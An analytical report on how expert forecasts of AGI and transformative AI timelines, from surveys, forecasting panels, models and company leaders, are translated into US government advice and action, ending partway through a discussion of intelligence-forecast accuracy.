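# How expert estimates of near-term transformative AI reach government decisions

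## What an expert estimate is, and what counts as government action

Academic researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies publish estimates of when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to remake the economy or shift the balance of power between states. Governments receive those estimates, often second-hand, and have to decide whether to spend money, hire people or pass laws in response. Much of the outcome depends on who rewrites the estimate for officials and which agency receives it.

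In October 2026 the White House gave a new task force 120 days to work out how the federal government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, so the deadline is in mid-February 2027. Earlier in the year, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) noted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top laboratories, expected human-level systems within one to four years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has since said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The task force will use between a ninth and a sixth of that time to produce advice, which someone must still turn into a law, a budget or an order. The four months of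 study would not be a concern if human-level AI arrived twenty years later than Hassabis expects.

### Transformative AI, AGI and timelines

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy or security on the scale of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy introduced the idea in 2016, with a threshold of a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often express this threshold as a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The definition concerns only effects, so a collection of fairly narrow systems could meet it.

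*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI's charter has nearly the same wording, and Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, use the term in roughly this sense. (Language models drafted most of their text, which the human authors directed and checked.) Others define AGI differently. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A system might do most paid work well and still fall short of that. Some definitions require a machine that pursues goals without human direction, or one that can automate AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' account of a policy roundtable at the US Capitol,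 quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling AGI "not a super useful term".

Expert estimates and policy advice both depend on how advanced AI is defined. In 2024 war games cited by Sarma and colleagues, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median dates for human-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

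On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* explains. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but a federal memo on super intelligence may now concern ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms.

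A *timeline* is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will arrive. Useful timelines give probabilities by date, such as 10 per cent by one year and 50 per cent by a later one, because planners need to know about the early possibilities as well as the middle of the range. Hassabis's "two to three years", as the press reported it, has no probability attached, so a listener cannot tell whether he means an even chance or near certainty.

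The meaning of an estimate also depends on which event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so that lag may be a poor guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

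### Forecasts, evaluations and assessments of harm

Officials receive three different products under the heading of AI risk, and it is easy to take one for another.

- A forecast of arrival is a claim about the future: Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.
- A capability evaluation is a test of a system that already exists: in December 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take people nearly five hours.
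- An assessment of harm is a judgement about what damage could follow and how likely it is: in December 2026 the White House repeated the government's view that recent cryptography discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

To turn an evaluation result, such as METR's five hours, into a year for AGI, forecasters have to assume a rate of improvement and a threshold for AGI, and people dispute both. A high score also doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. As Sarma and colleagues point out, whether a new hacking ability helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on the practical barriers to using it. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable similarly thought existing benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic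 risk.

The opposite mistake is to be reassured by a forecast that AGI is far off. Systems well short of AGI could do serious damage in cybersecurity or biology. An official who puts off work on AI-assisted pathogens because AGI is said to be twenty years away has mistaken a forecast of when AGI will arrive for an assessment of the harm AI could do before then.

The White House task force has asked for an assessment of harm from the president's science advisers, who are to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". As Gold describes them, none of these topics covers when more capable systems will arrive, although the arrival date determines how long the government has to act on the findings.

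### From estimate to decision in six links

Six things have to happen before an estimate changes what a government does.

1. **An expert produces the estimate.** Failure here means that no estimate exists, or that it is too vague ever to be wrong. A mixture of motives can also spoil it. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, Tom's Guide reports. His date may be right all the same, but a reader cannot easily tell how much of the urgency is forecast and how much is campaigning.

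2. **Someone puts it into a form that officials can use.** Sarma and colleagues think that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts partly because this step is missing. A 20 per cent chance of some event tells a minister little about whether a particular measure would change the 20 per cent. The typical failure is a carefully argued probability with no options attached.

3. **It reaches the right people in time.** Much AI forecasting appears on blogs, discussion forums and prediction markets, which many officials have no particular reason to read. Formal reports have the reverse problem, since they arrive through proper channels but late: the *International AI Safety Report*, a large expert review first published in January 2025, needed two extra updates that autumn because the technology had outrun its annual cycle. Delivery can also stop altogether. CAISSI, the US Commerce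 Department's centre for testing advanced AI, has ceased to publish its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

4. **A body with the duty and the power to act takes it up.** Many bodies have one without the other. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but does not regulate them, so an alarming result there has to find a second owner before it can bind anyone. In the United States, speakers at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable described government efforts as fragmented and aimed largely at today's applications. An estimate about the systems of 2030 may then belong to nobody.

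5. **That body ranks the estimate against other claims.** Officials who accept the same forecast can still disagree about its rank, because they differ over how much risk to tolerate and what else they want. Trump has put keeping America's lead over China ahead of new regulation, as The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* relates. A low rank is a legitimate result. The failure to look for at this link is an estimate that loses without anyone having made the comparison.

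6. **The body acts.** Failure here can be a decision without a budget or a plan that nobody staffs. Often it is another study, commissioned in place of the decision.

Estimates do not always pass through these links in order. A chief executive can tell a president directly when he expects transformative AI, without going through an adviser. Forecasts also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, an observation about progress in computer chips that the industry adopted as its schedule. Optimistic AI forecasts may likewise attract money that helps them come true. Distinguishing the links is still useful because problems at each one need different solutions. For example, a better survey of experts will not help an estimate that has stalled because no agency has the power to act on it.

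### Institutional action and the warning-response gap

An *institutional action* is a decision that commits money, staff, legal power or a binding plan. A speech or study alone does not count, because governments make speeches and commission studies even about dangers they go on to neglect.

Section 1535 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, narrowly counts as government action. It provides for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the Secretary of Defense, according to the summary in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The committee must meet quarterly, assess where AI is heading and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Much of what the law requires is analysis, but officials now have a legal duty to deliver it by a set date,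 and Congress can demand the result.

The White House task force's first meeting does not count as government action, because it discussed no new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. AI companies' own promises don't count either, though they might change behaviour more than a weak statute would. For example, CNA reports that six firms agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but the accord is voluntary and a company can withdraw its promise.

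The *warning-response gap* is the difference between what an assessment called for and what the responsible bodies did before the event. An analyst can measure it in money, staff, rules, plans and time elapsed, but each measure can mislead in a different way.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the Associated Press reports. It lost one director within days of the appointment in April 2026 and the next after a few months, and in November it still had no permanent head. This is probably a warning-response gap, but measuring it requires comparing CAISSI's resources with what an assessment asked for, rather than with Britain's. Sarma and colleagues urge government funders to make such testing a priority, but they don't say how much funding it needs.

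Rules are easier to check than plans because they are public, so anyone can compare them with the recommendation clause by clause. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in January 2026 that the US government had yet to develop robust contingency plans for future systems that pose systemic risks. Outsiders can count only the plans a government admits to having, so if there are classified plans, the real gap is smaller than it appears.

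Elapsed time is perhaps the easiest measure to misuse, although it seems the most objective. The Federation of American Scientists included among its policy options a government-wide coordination hub for advanced AI risk, modelled in part on the National Counterterrorism Center. Nine months later the White House announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. That would be a quick response, but the order of events does not show that the proposal led to the task force. The two also differ, since the four officials named in Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) all have other agencies or offices to run, which is not much like a standing centre with its own analysts.

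Transformative AI poses a further difficulty because it has not happened yet. An analyst can measure the gap only up to the present day, not to a fixed end date as with a past disaster, and the gap may still close.

### When doing nothing is reasonable

A gap does not prove that anyone was at fault, because the estimate may have been wrong, and the history of AGI forecasting gives good reason to suspect so. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI which found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. Individual experts also change their estimates. In December 2025 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away; by May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or a little sooner, and then 2028 or 2029. An agency that had built its programme on the December figure would have been rewriting it within months, with no assurance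 that his next revision would go in the same direction.

Action may also cost more than it saves. A simple rule from decision analysis makes the comparison explicit. Leaving aside any other benefits, a measure is worth taking when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of that loss which the measure would prevent, and *C* the full cost of the measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 2 per cent chance of happening, and that a testing programme would prevent a tenth of the loss. The programme is then worth up to $2 billion. If the true probability is a hundred times lower, it is still worth $20 million. A cheap measure can survive a very large error in the forecast, while an expensive one cannot.

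A forecast of AGI does not give even *p*, because AGI could arrive without causing a disaster. The value of *r* is often little better than a guess. *C* is also easy to understate. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that favour large firms over start-ups, rules that severely limit defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody begins and so nobody can count. They also present the opposing argument that trained evaluators and monitoring systems would keep their value even if transformative AI did not arrive until 2050. But they warn that the appeal to catastrophe, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

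Their answer is to favour measures that are useful across many possible dates. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable reached much the same conclusion and called such measures "no-regrets" actions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, co-organised and funded that event, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with more mixed sponsorship. The term "no-regrets" is also a little overstated, because money and skilled staff always have other uses, and an agency that spends them on AI may later wish it had used them elsewhere.

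Hindsight makes this harder to judge. If a warning gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance, the disaster will probably not happen, and its absence does not show that officials were right to ignore the warning. If it does happen, officials who weighed the warning and had good reasons not to act were not necessarily wrong. It helps a great deal if they wrote those reasons down at the time, because otherwise an outsider cannot tell whether they considered the warning or never read it.

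## What experts currently estimate, and why their dates differ by decades

Published central estimates of when AI will match or surpass people at work range from about 2027 to 2116. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology, but a surprising amount comes from how the questions are worded.

### The main estimates

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Its best-known question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. The questions in the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* were nearly identical, so the two rounds are roughly comparable.

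*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts conducted the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, and about 10 per cent of recipients replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, gives the median year for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

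The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has newer figures, from April and May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and policy researchers, as well as "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong forecasting records. According to Gizmodo, it recruited experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

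Individuals publish dates too. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI automates its own research and improves rapidly. He gives his own estimates in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reaffirmed his forecast at Davos in January 2026.

| Who, and when | Event | Central estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
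| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2098 | Portfolio |
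| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Scott Alexander | AI is capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | Models perform at Nobel level in several fields | 2027 to 2028, no probability given | Sarma and colleagues |

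Metaculus has to choose criteria that somebody can check, so its target is narrower and probably easier than most people's idea of AGI. The panel's target is much harder. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Some of the 17-year gap between the two estimates therefore comes from different definitions of AGI rather than disagreement about AI.

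It would also be wrong to report the panel's result as "experts expect AGI in 2050". The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the middle date only on the assumption that it does. Multiplying the probabilities gives roughly:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 per cent
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 per cent

By this calculation, the chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers, but they show how much the condition matters. For an agency with a long planning cycle, the 20% chance by 2039 is probably more useful than the 50% date.

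Panellists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks electricity as a technology of the century and agriculture as a technology of the millennium. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher by then, well above their rough 20 per cent for AGI by 2039. The 20 per cent is a median, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the panel seems to think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

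Similarly, the title of *AI 2027* does not give every co-author's central forecast. Alexander, one of them, gives only a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027.

### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

The widest gap in the table is between two estimates from the same 2023 survey. Researchers' median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable.

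Respondents put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks, which is inconsistent if taken literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than a person, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every job, not when they actually would, so this doesn't settle why the medians for tasks and occupations differ. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, since "occupation" may bring to mind a whole workplace, with customers and legal duties, while "task" suggests an isolated piece of work. In the 2022 round, each respondent also saw only a random selection of the questions. If AI Impacts kept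 that design, the two medians come partly from different people.

AI Impacts says the two questions usually get very different answers, as they did in 2023, and in the 2024 round the answers were still 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks definitions and wording explain part of it.

The two forecasts are much closer at their early ends. Respondents in 2023 gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 10 per cent chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2037. A department that prepares for one-in-ten dangers would therefore have faced a gap of ten years, rather than the 69 years between the medians. Averaging the medians would give it a date in the early 2080s, which is not a forecast of either outcome.

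### How forecasters calculate a date

Surveys collect opinions. Other forecasters build models, and the review by Sarma and colleagues at RAND covers both.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, projected when developers would have computing power comparable to the human brain's. Her median date for AGI was around 2050. Analysts using newer data in similar models get central estimates of around 2030. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in that input can move the projected date by decades. Nobody has shown that a machine with as much computing power as a brain would be as intelligent as a person.

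Other forecasters extend a measured trend. METR's "time horizon", the measure behind its five-hour result for Claude Opus 4.5, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. From five hours, a 40-hour working week is three doublings away:

5 → 10 → 20 → 40 hours, in 3 × 7 = 21 months

That points to the second half of 2027. With the faster doubling seen in later data, RAND's reviewers thought week-long projects might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. These dates are for week-long software tasks, not for AGI.

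Dates have moved earlier under all these methods. In 2020, Metaculus users put AGI at about 2070, nearly four decades later than they did in early 2026. RAND's reviewers find the shift more convincing because the methods are independent, but the methods are probably less independent than this implies. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all watched the same AI models come out, so if one group overreacted, the others may well have too.

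It is nonetheless unusual for AGI forecasts to move closer. Forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, so their predicted dates moved later as time passed. The AI Impacts median, however, came 19 years closer between the 2016 and 2024 surveys.

None of this shows that the newer dates are more accurate. Forecasters normally earn trust through a record of many resolved predictions, in which, for example, about a fifth of the events they gave a 20 per cent chance happened. One of the RAND review's main findings is that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check AGI dates this way. Metaculus has a good record on its resolved questions, but most of those questions are a poor guide to an unprecedented event.

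RAND's review also warrants some caution. Three language models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote much of the text. The companies that make them have a stake in the subject, and the review assesses such companies' forecasts. The human authors disclosed the models' role and saw no systematic slant in the errors they caught, which included non-existent papers and conflated concepts.

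In at least one place, the text still confuses two surveys. The chapter on methods says the 2023 survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it is far less demanding than the 2023 survey's "every task better and more cheaply". A human author could have made the same mistake. But an official who relied on that passage would think researchers had given 2047 as the date for a much easier achievement.

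### What forecasters still disagree about

Experts would still give different dates if they had better definitions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. RAND's reviewers trace the disagreement over AGI to capability, diffusion and the speed of take-off.

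On capability, experts disagree about whether developers can reach AGI by giving today's kind of system more computing power and data. People who think so rely on scaling laws, the observation that performance improves predictably as these inputs grow, and tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Yann LeCun, a winner of computing's Turing Award, thinks language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan, so developers need a different design. People who think a new approach is necessary give estimates from the 2030s to beyond 2050.

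Studies from 2024 found that AI models failed on unfamiliar problems, but the systems they tested are long out of date. RAND's reviewers suggest looking at training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If the resulting models can handle new kinds of problems, LeCun's position will be harder to defend. Higher scores on familiar tests would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them.

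Diffusion is the spread of a capability through the economy once it exists. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives an unusually explicit estimate of how long this will take. He puts an even chance on less than ten years passing between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. Adding ten years to his 2034 date gives the mid-2040s.

Workplace evidence on diffusion is mixed, and people's impressions of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the 19 per cent figure is mostly of historical interest, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust productivity claims based on users' own estimates.

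Take-off is the progress from human-level AI to systems far beyond it. If AI can do most AI research, each generation of systems could help to build the next, and years of progress might take months. Some experts instead expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow progress for a decade or more. Even a "slow" take-off can be fast by ordinary standards. The researcher Paul Christiano defines it as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

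The evidence that reaches governments on this point is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on whether AI could soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. These figures appear to come from a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. The superforecasters apparently raised their estimate to 18 per cent when asked to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. With only ten superforecasters, a few different answers could change that figure considerably.

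*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers, who disagreed widely about when a rapid take-off would come and how fast it would be. Many expected the leading companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. If so, governments and other outsiders might not learn of a rapid take-off until it was well advanced.

Company figures suggest that AI now does a large share of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code the company adds to its codebase. It also estimates that AI at least "collaborates" in over 90 per cent of its AI research and development work.

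These numbers measure how much AI is used, not how much faster research advances. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more automation just to maintain their current pace. They also propose that planners rethink longer timelines once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. It is unclear whether work in which AI "collaborates" counts towards that half, and the companies hold the records that would resolve the question.

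### How forecasters have done so far

Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check, and recent errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about a wide range of future events. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts in the field gave it 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

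One surprise does not discredit a forecaster, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happen and people hear more about surprises. But something similar soon happened to the 2026 panel. The institute asked the panel to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. About five-sixths of the predicted gain had occurred with more than seven months of the year left.

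Superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts about how AI would perform at the Olympiad. But in 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Officials therefore cannot assume that either group is always more cautious.

The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first panel report after outside readers found an error connected with a question in which panellists predicted others' judgements. In 2026 the institute asked panellists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which also requires them to predict others' judgements. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks that colleagues will take five years to recognise it should answer 2045.

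Company leaders' forecasts are now reaching their dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government, which was preparing its AI Action Plan, that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. By January 2026 Amodei expected Nobel-level performance across several fields within one to two years, which could be as late as January 2028. His earlier remark that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" is almost impossible to prove wrong because it gives only the earliest date. The 2025 submission is easier to check, although the result will depend on what counts as powerful.

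### Do governments give industry dates too much weight?

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that investment in AI companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI, and that politicians faced with hard problems are inclined to accept that promise. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes AI's supposedly transformative effects as central to the companies' sales pitch to investors. The companies' enormous spending on data centres is weak independent support for their dates, because the same people often make both the forecasts and the investments.

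Evidence also suggests that the industry's confidence is not typical. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Another survey, quoted by Tech Brew (2025), found more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology.

Salvaggio's main statistic does not quite support his title. He cites a survey in which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence questioned 475 AI researchers, and 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. They were judging one method, and a researcher who rejects it can still expect AGI soon by another route.

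Some researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI but still give early dates for it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Just over 52 per cent said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 22 per cent said that AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years, which makes 66 per cent in all. Since the two groups total more than 100 per cent, at least 18 per cent of respondents must belong to both. A small media poll is weak evidence about researchers in general.

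A forecaster's commercial interest is a reason to check the forecast, but it does not make the forecast false. Leaders of AI laboratories see unreleased models and internal results that survey respondents do not. But an official usually cannot tell whether a leader's confident date comes from that private knowledge or from the need to raise money.

The other reply to Salvaggio is that expert medians have lagged behind events. AI Impacts' median moved by about 12 years between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, only 14 months apart. The 2042 figure was already 21 months old when it was published, and its sample probably included few staff from the leading companies. Together with the underestimates of the Olympiad and the METR measurement, these are fair grounds for treating published medians as somewhat late.

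No AGI forecasts have resolved, so there is no record from which to work out how much too late experts' dates might be. Underestimating progress on software tasks by half a year does not necessarily mean misdating AGI by 20 years. The panel has also not moved quickly towards the companies' position. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the ten-point scale.

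Salvaggio's objection therefore applies most strongly to a government that plans only for the companies' dates. It does much less to justify ignoring those dates, because even the slower panel's figures imply about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039.

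## How an estimate is turned into advice

An official who reads that AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039 still has to decide what to do. An adviser can report the probability and explain how well founded it is. The adviser can also describe a scenario without giving a probability, and ask what the government would need if it happened. A third option is to name a trigger, which is an event or measurement that starts an action agreed beforehand.

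### Probabilities in words

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites was a "serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds he meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planners had assumed much lower odds. The board members had all approved the sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the odds. When Kent asked the others for theirs, the answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

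Kent drew up a chart that assigned numbers to five phrases. "Probable" meant about 75 per cent, give or take 12 points. Colleagues whom he called "poets" thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of printing the chart in the official estimates.

Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the Bay of Pigs landing's chance of success at about 30 per cent. But in writing they told President John F. Kennedy, more vaguely, that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

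American intelligence agencies now have an official version of Kent's chart. It is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a likelihood must use these terms:

| Term | Accepted synonym | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
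| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Suppose a panel gives AGI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 40 per cent chance by the end of 2030. An analyst who follows the directive will write that AGI is "very unlikely" by 2027 and "unlikely" by 2030. Both statements are correct, but a cabinet secretary who skims them will probably conclude that the matter can wait.

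The cost-benefit rule *p* × *r* × *L* > *C* gives a different impression. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AGI would have a one-in-twenty chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster soon after it arrived, and that a testing programme would prevent a tenth of the loss. The programme is then worth up to:

- for arrival by 2027: 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $750 million
- for arrival by 2030: 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

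So the government could reasonably spend 75 times CAISSI's annual budget on an event that its analysts call "very unlikely". If the disaster would cost ten times as much, the government could reasonably spend ten times more, but its analysts would still call the event "very unlikely".

The bands also hide changes. An estimate could more than double, from 21 to 44 per cent, and AGI would still be called "unlikely". Kent's chart has no phrase for 15 per cent, because its lowest band stops at 12 per cent and the next begins at 20.

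Printing the number beside the word is an obvious remedy, and ICD 203 does not forbid it. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages into two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to an article published by the CIA. Nearly four decades later, ODNI was still looking for better ways to convey uncertainty.

ICD 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgement, which concerns the evidence and reasoning behind it. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence. A research note from National Intelligence University traces the rule's history. The flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. Congress later required reviews of how well analysts expressed uncertainty, and the 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to explain the basis for their confidence.

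In the AI example, an analyst might write: "AGI is very unlikely by the end of 2027. We have low confidence in this judgement because no AGI forecast has yet resolved." Here "low confidence" means that the 15 per cent estimate could be badly wrong in either direction, but a hurried reader may think it means that AGI is even less likely than the first sentence suggests.

Under the directive, analysts must also consider alternatives when an improbable event could have large effects, and should identify indicators that would change its estimated likelihood. By that standard, AGI should get more than a brief mention even if it is judged "very unlikely". But the directive covers the intelligence agencies' analysis, so the White House task force may not have to follow it, even though the Director of National Intelligence is in charge of both the agencies and the task force.

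In practice, analysts use these terms more loosely than the directive prescribes. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls the table cumbersome and thinks analysts are "quite unlikely" to use it, meaning less than 30 per cent of the time, a range that matches none of the table's bands. The writer also treats "likely" as stronger than "probable", although ICD 203 lists them as synonyms. If people in the profession disagree about what these words mean, their readers probably will too.

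Such standards may not improve the analysis. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that prominent insiders shaped the profession's methods without testing them properly, and that some of those methods could be making the analysis worse. They offer these claims as hypotheses to test.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

The evidence on the forecasts themselves is more encouraging, at least over short periods. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that one strategic intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. The unit gave its forecasts as numerical probabilities, which few analysts do. Subject experts established whether each event had happened. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50 per cent to an event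 that happened or below 50 per cent to one that did not.

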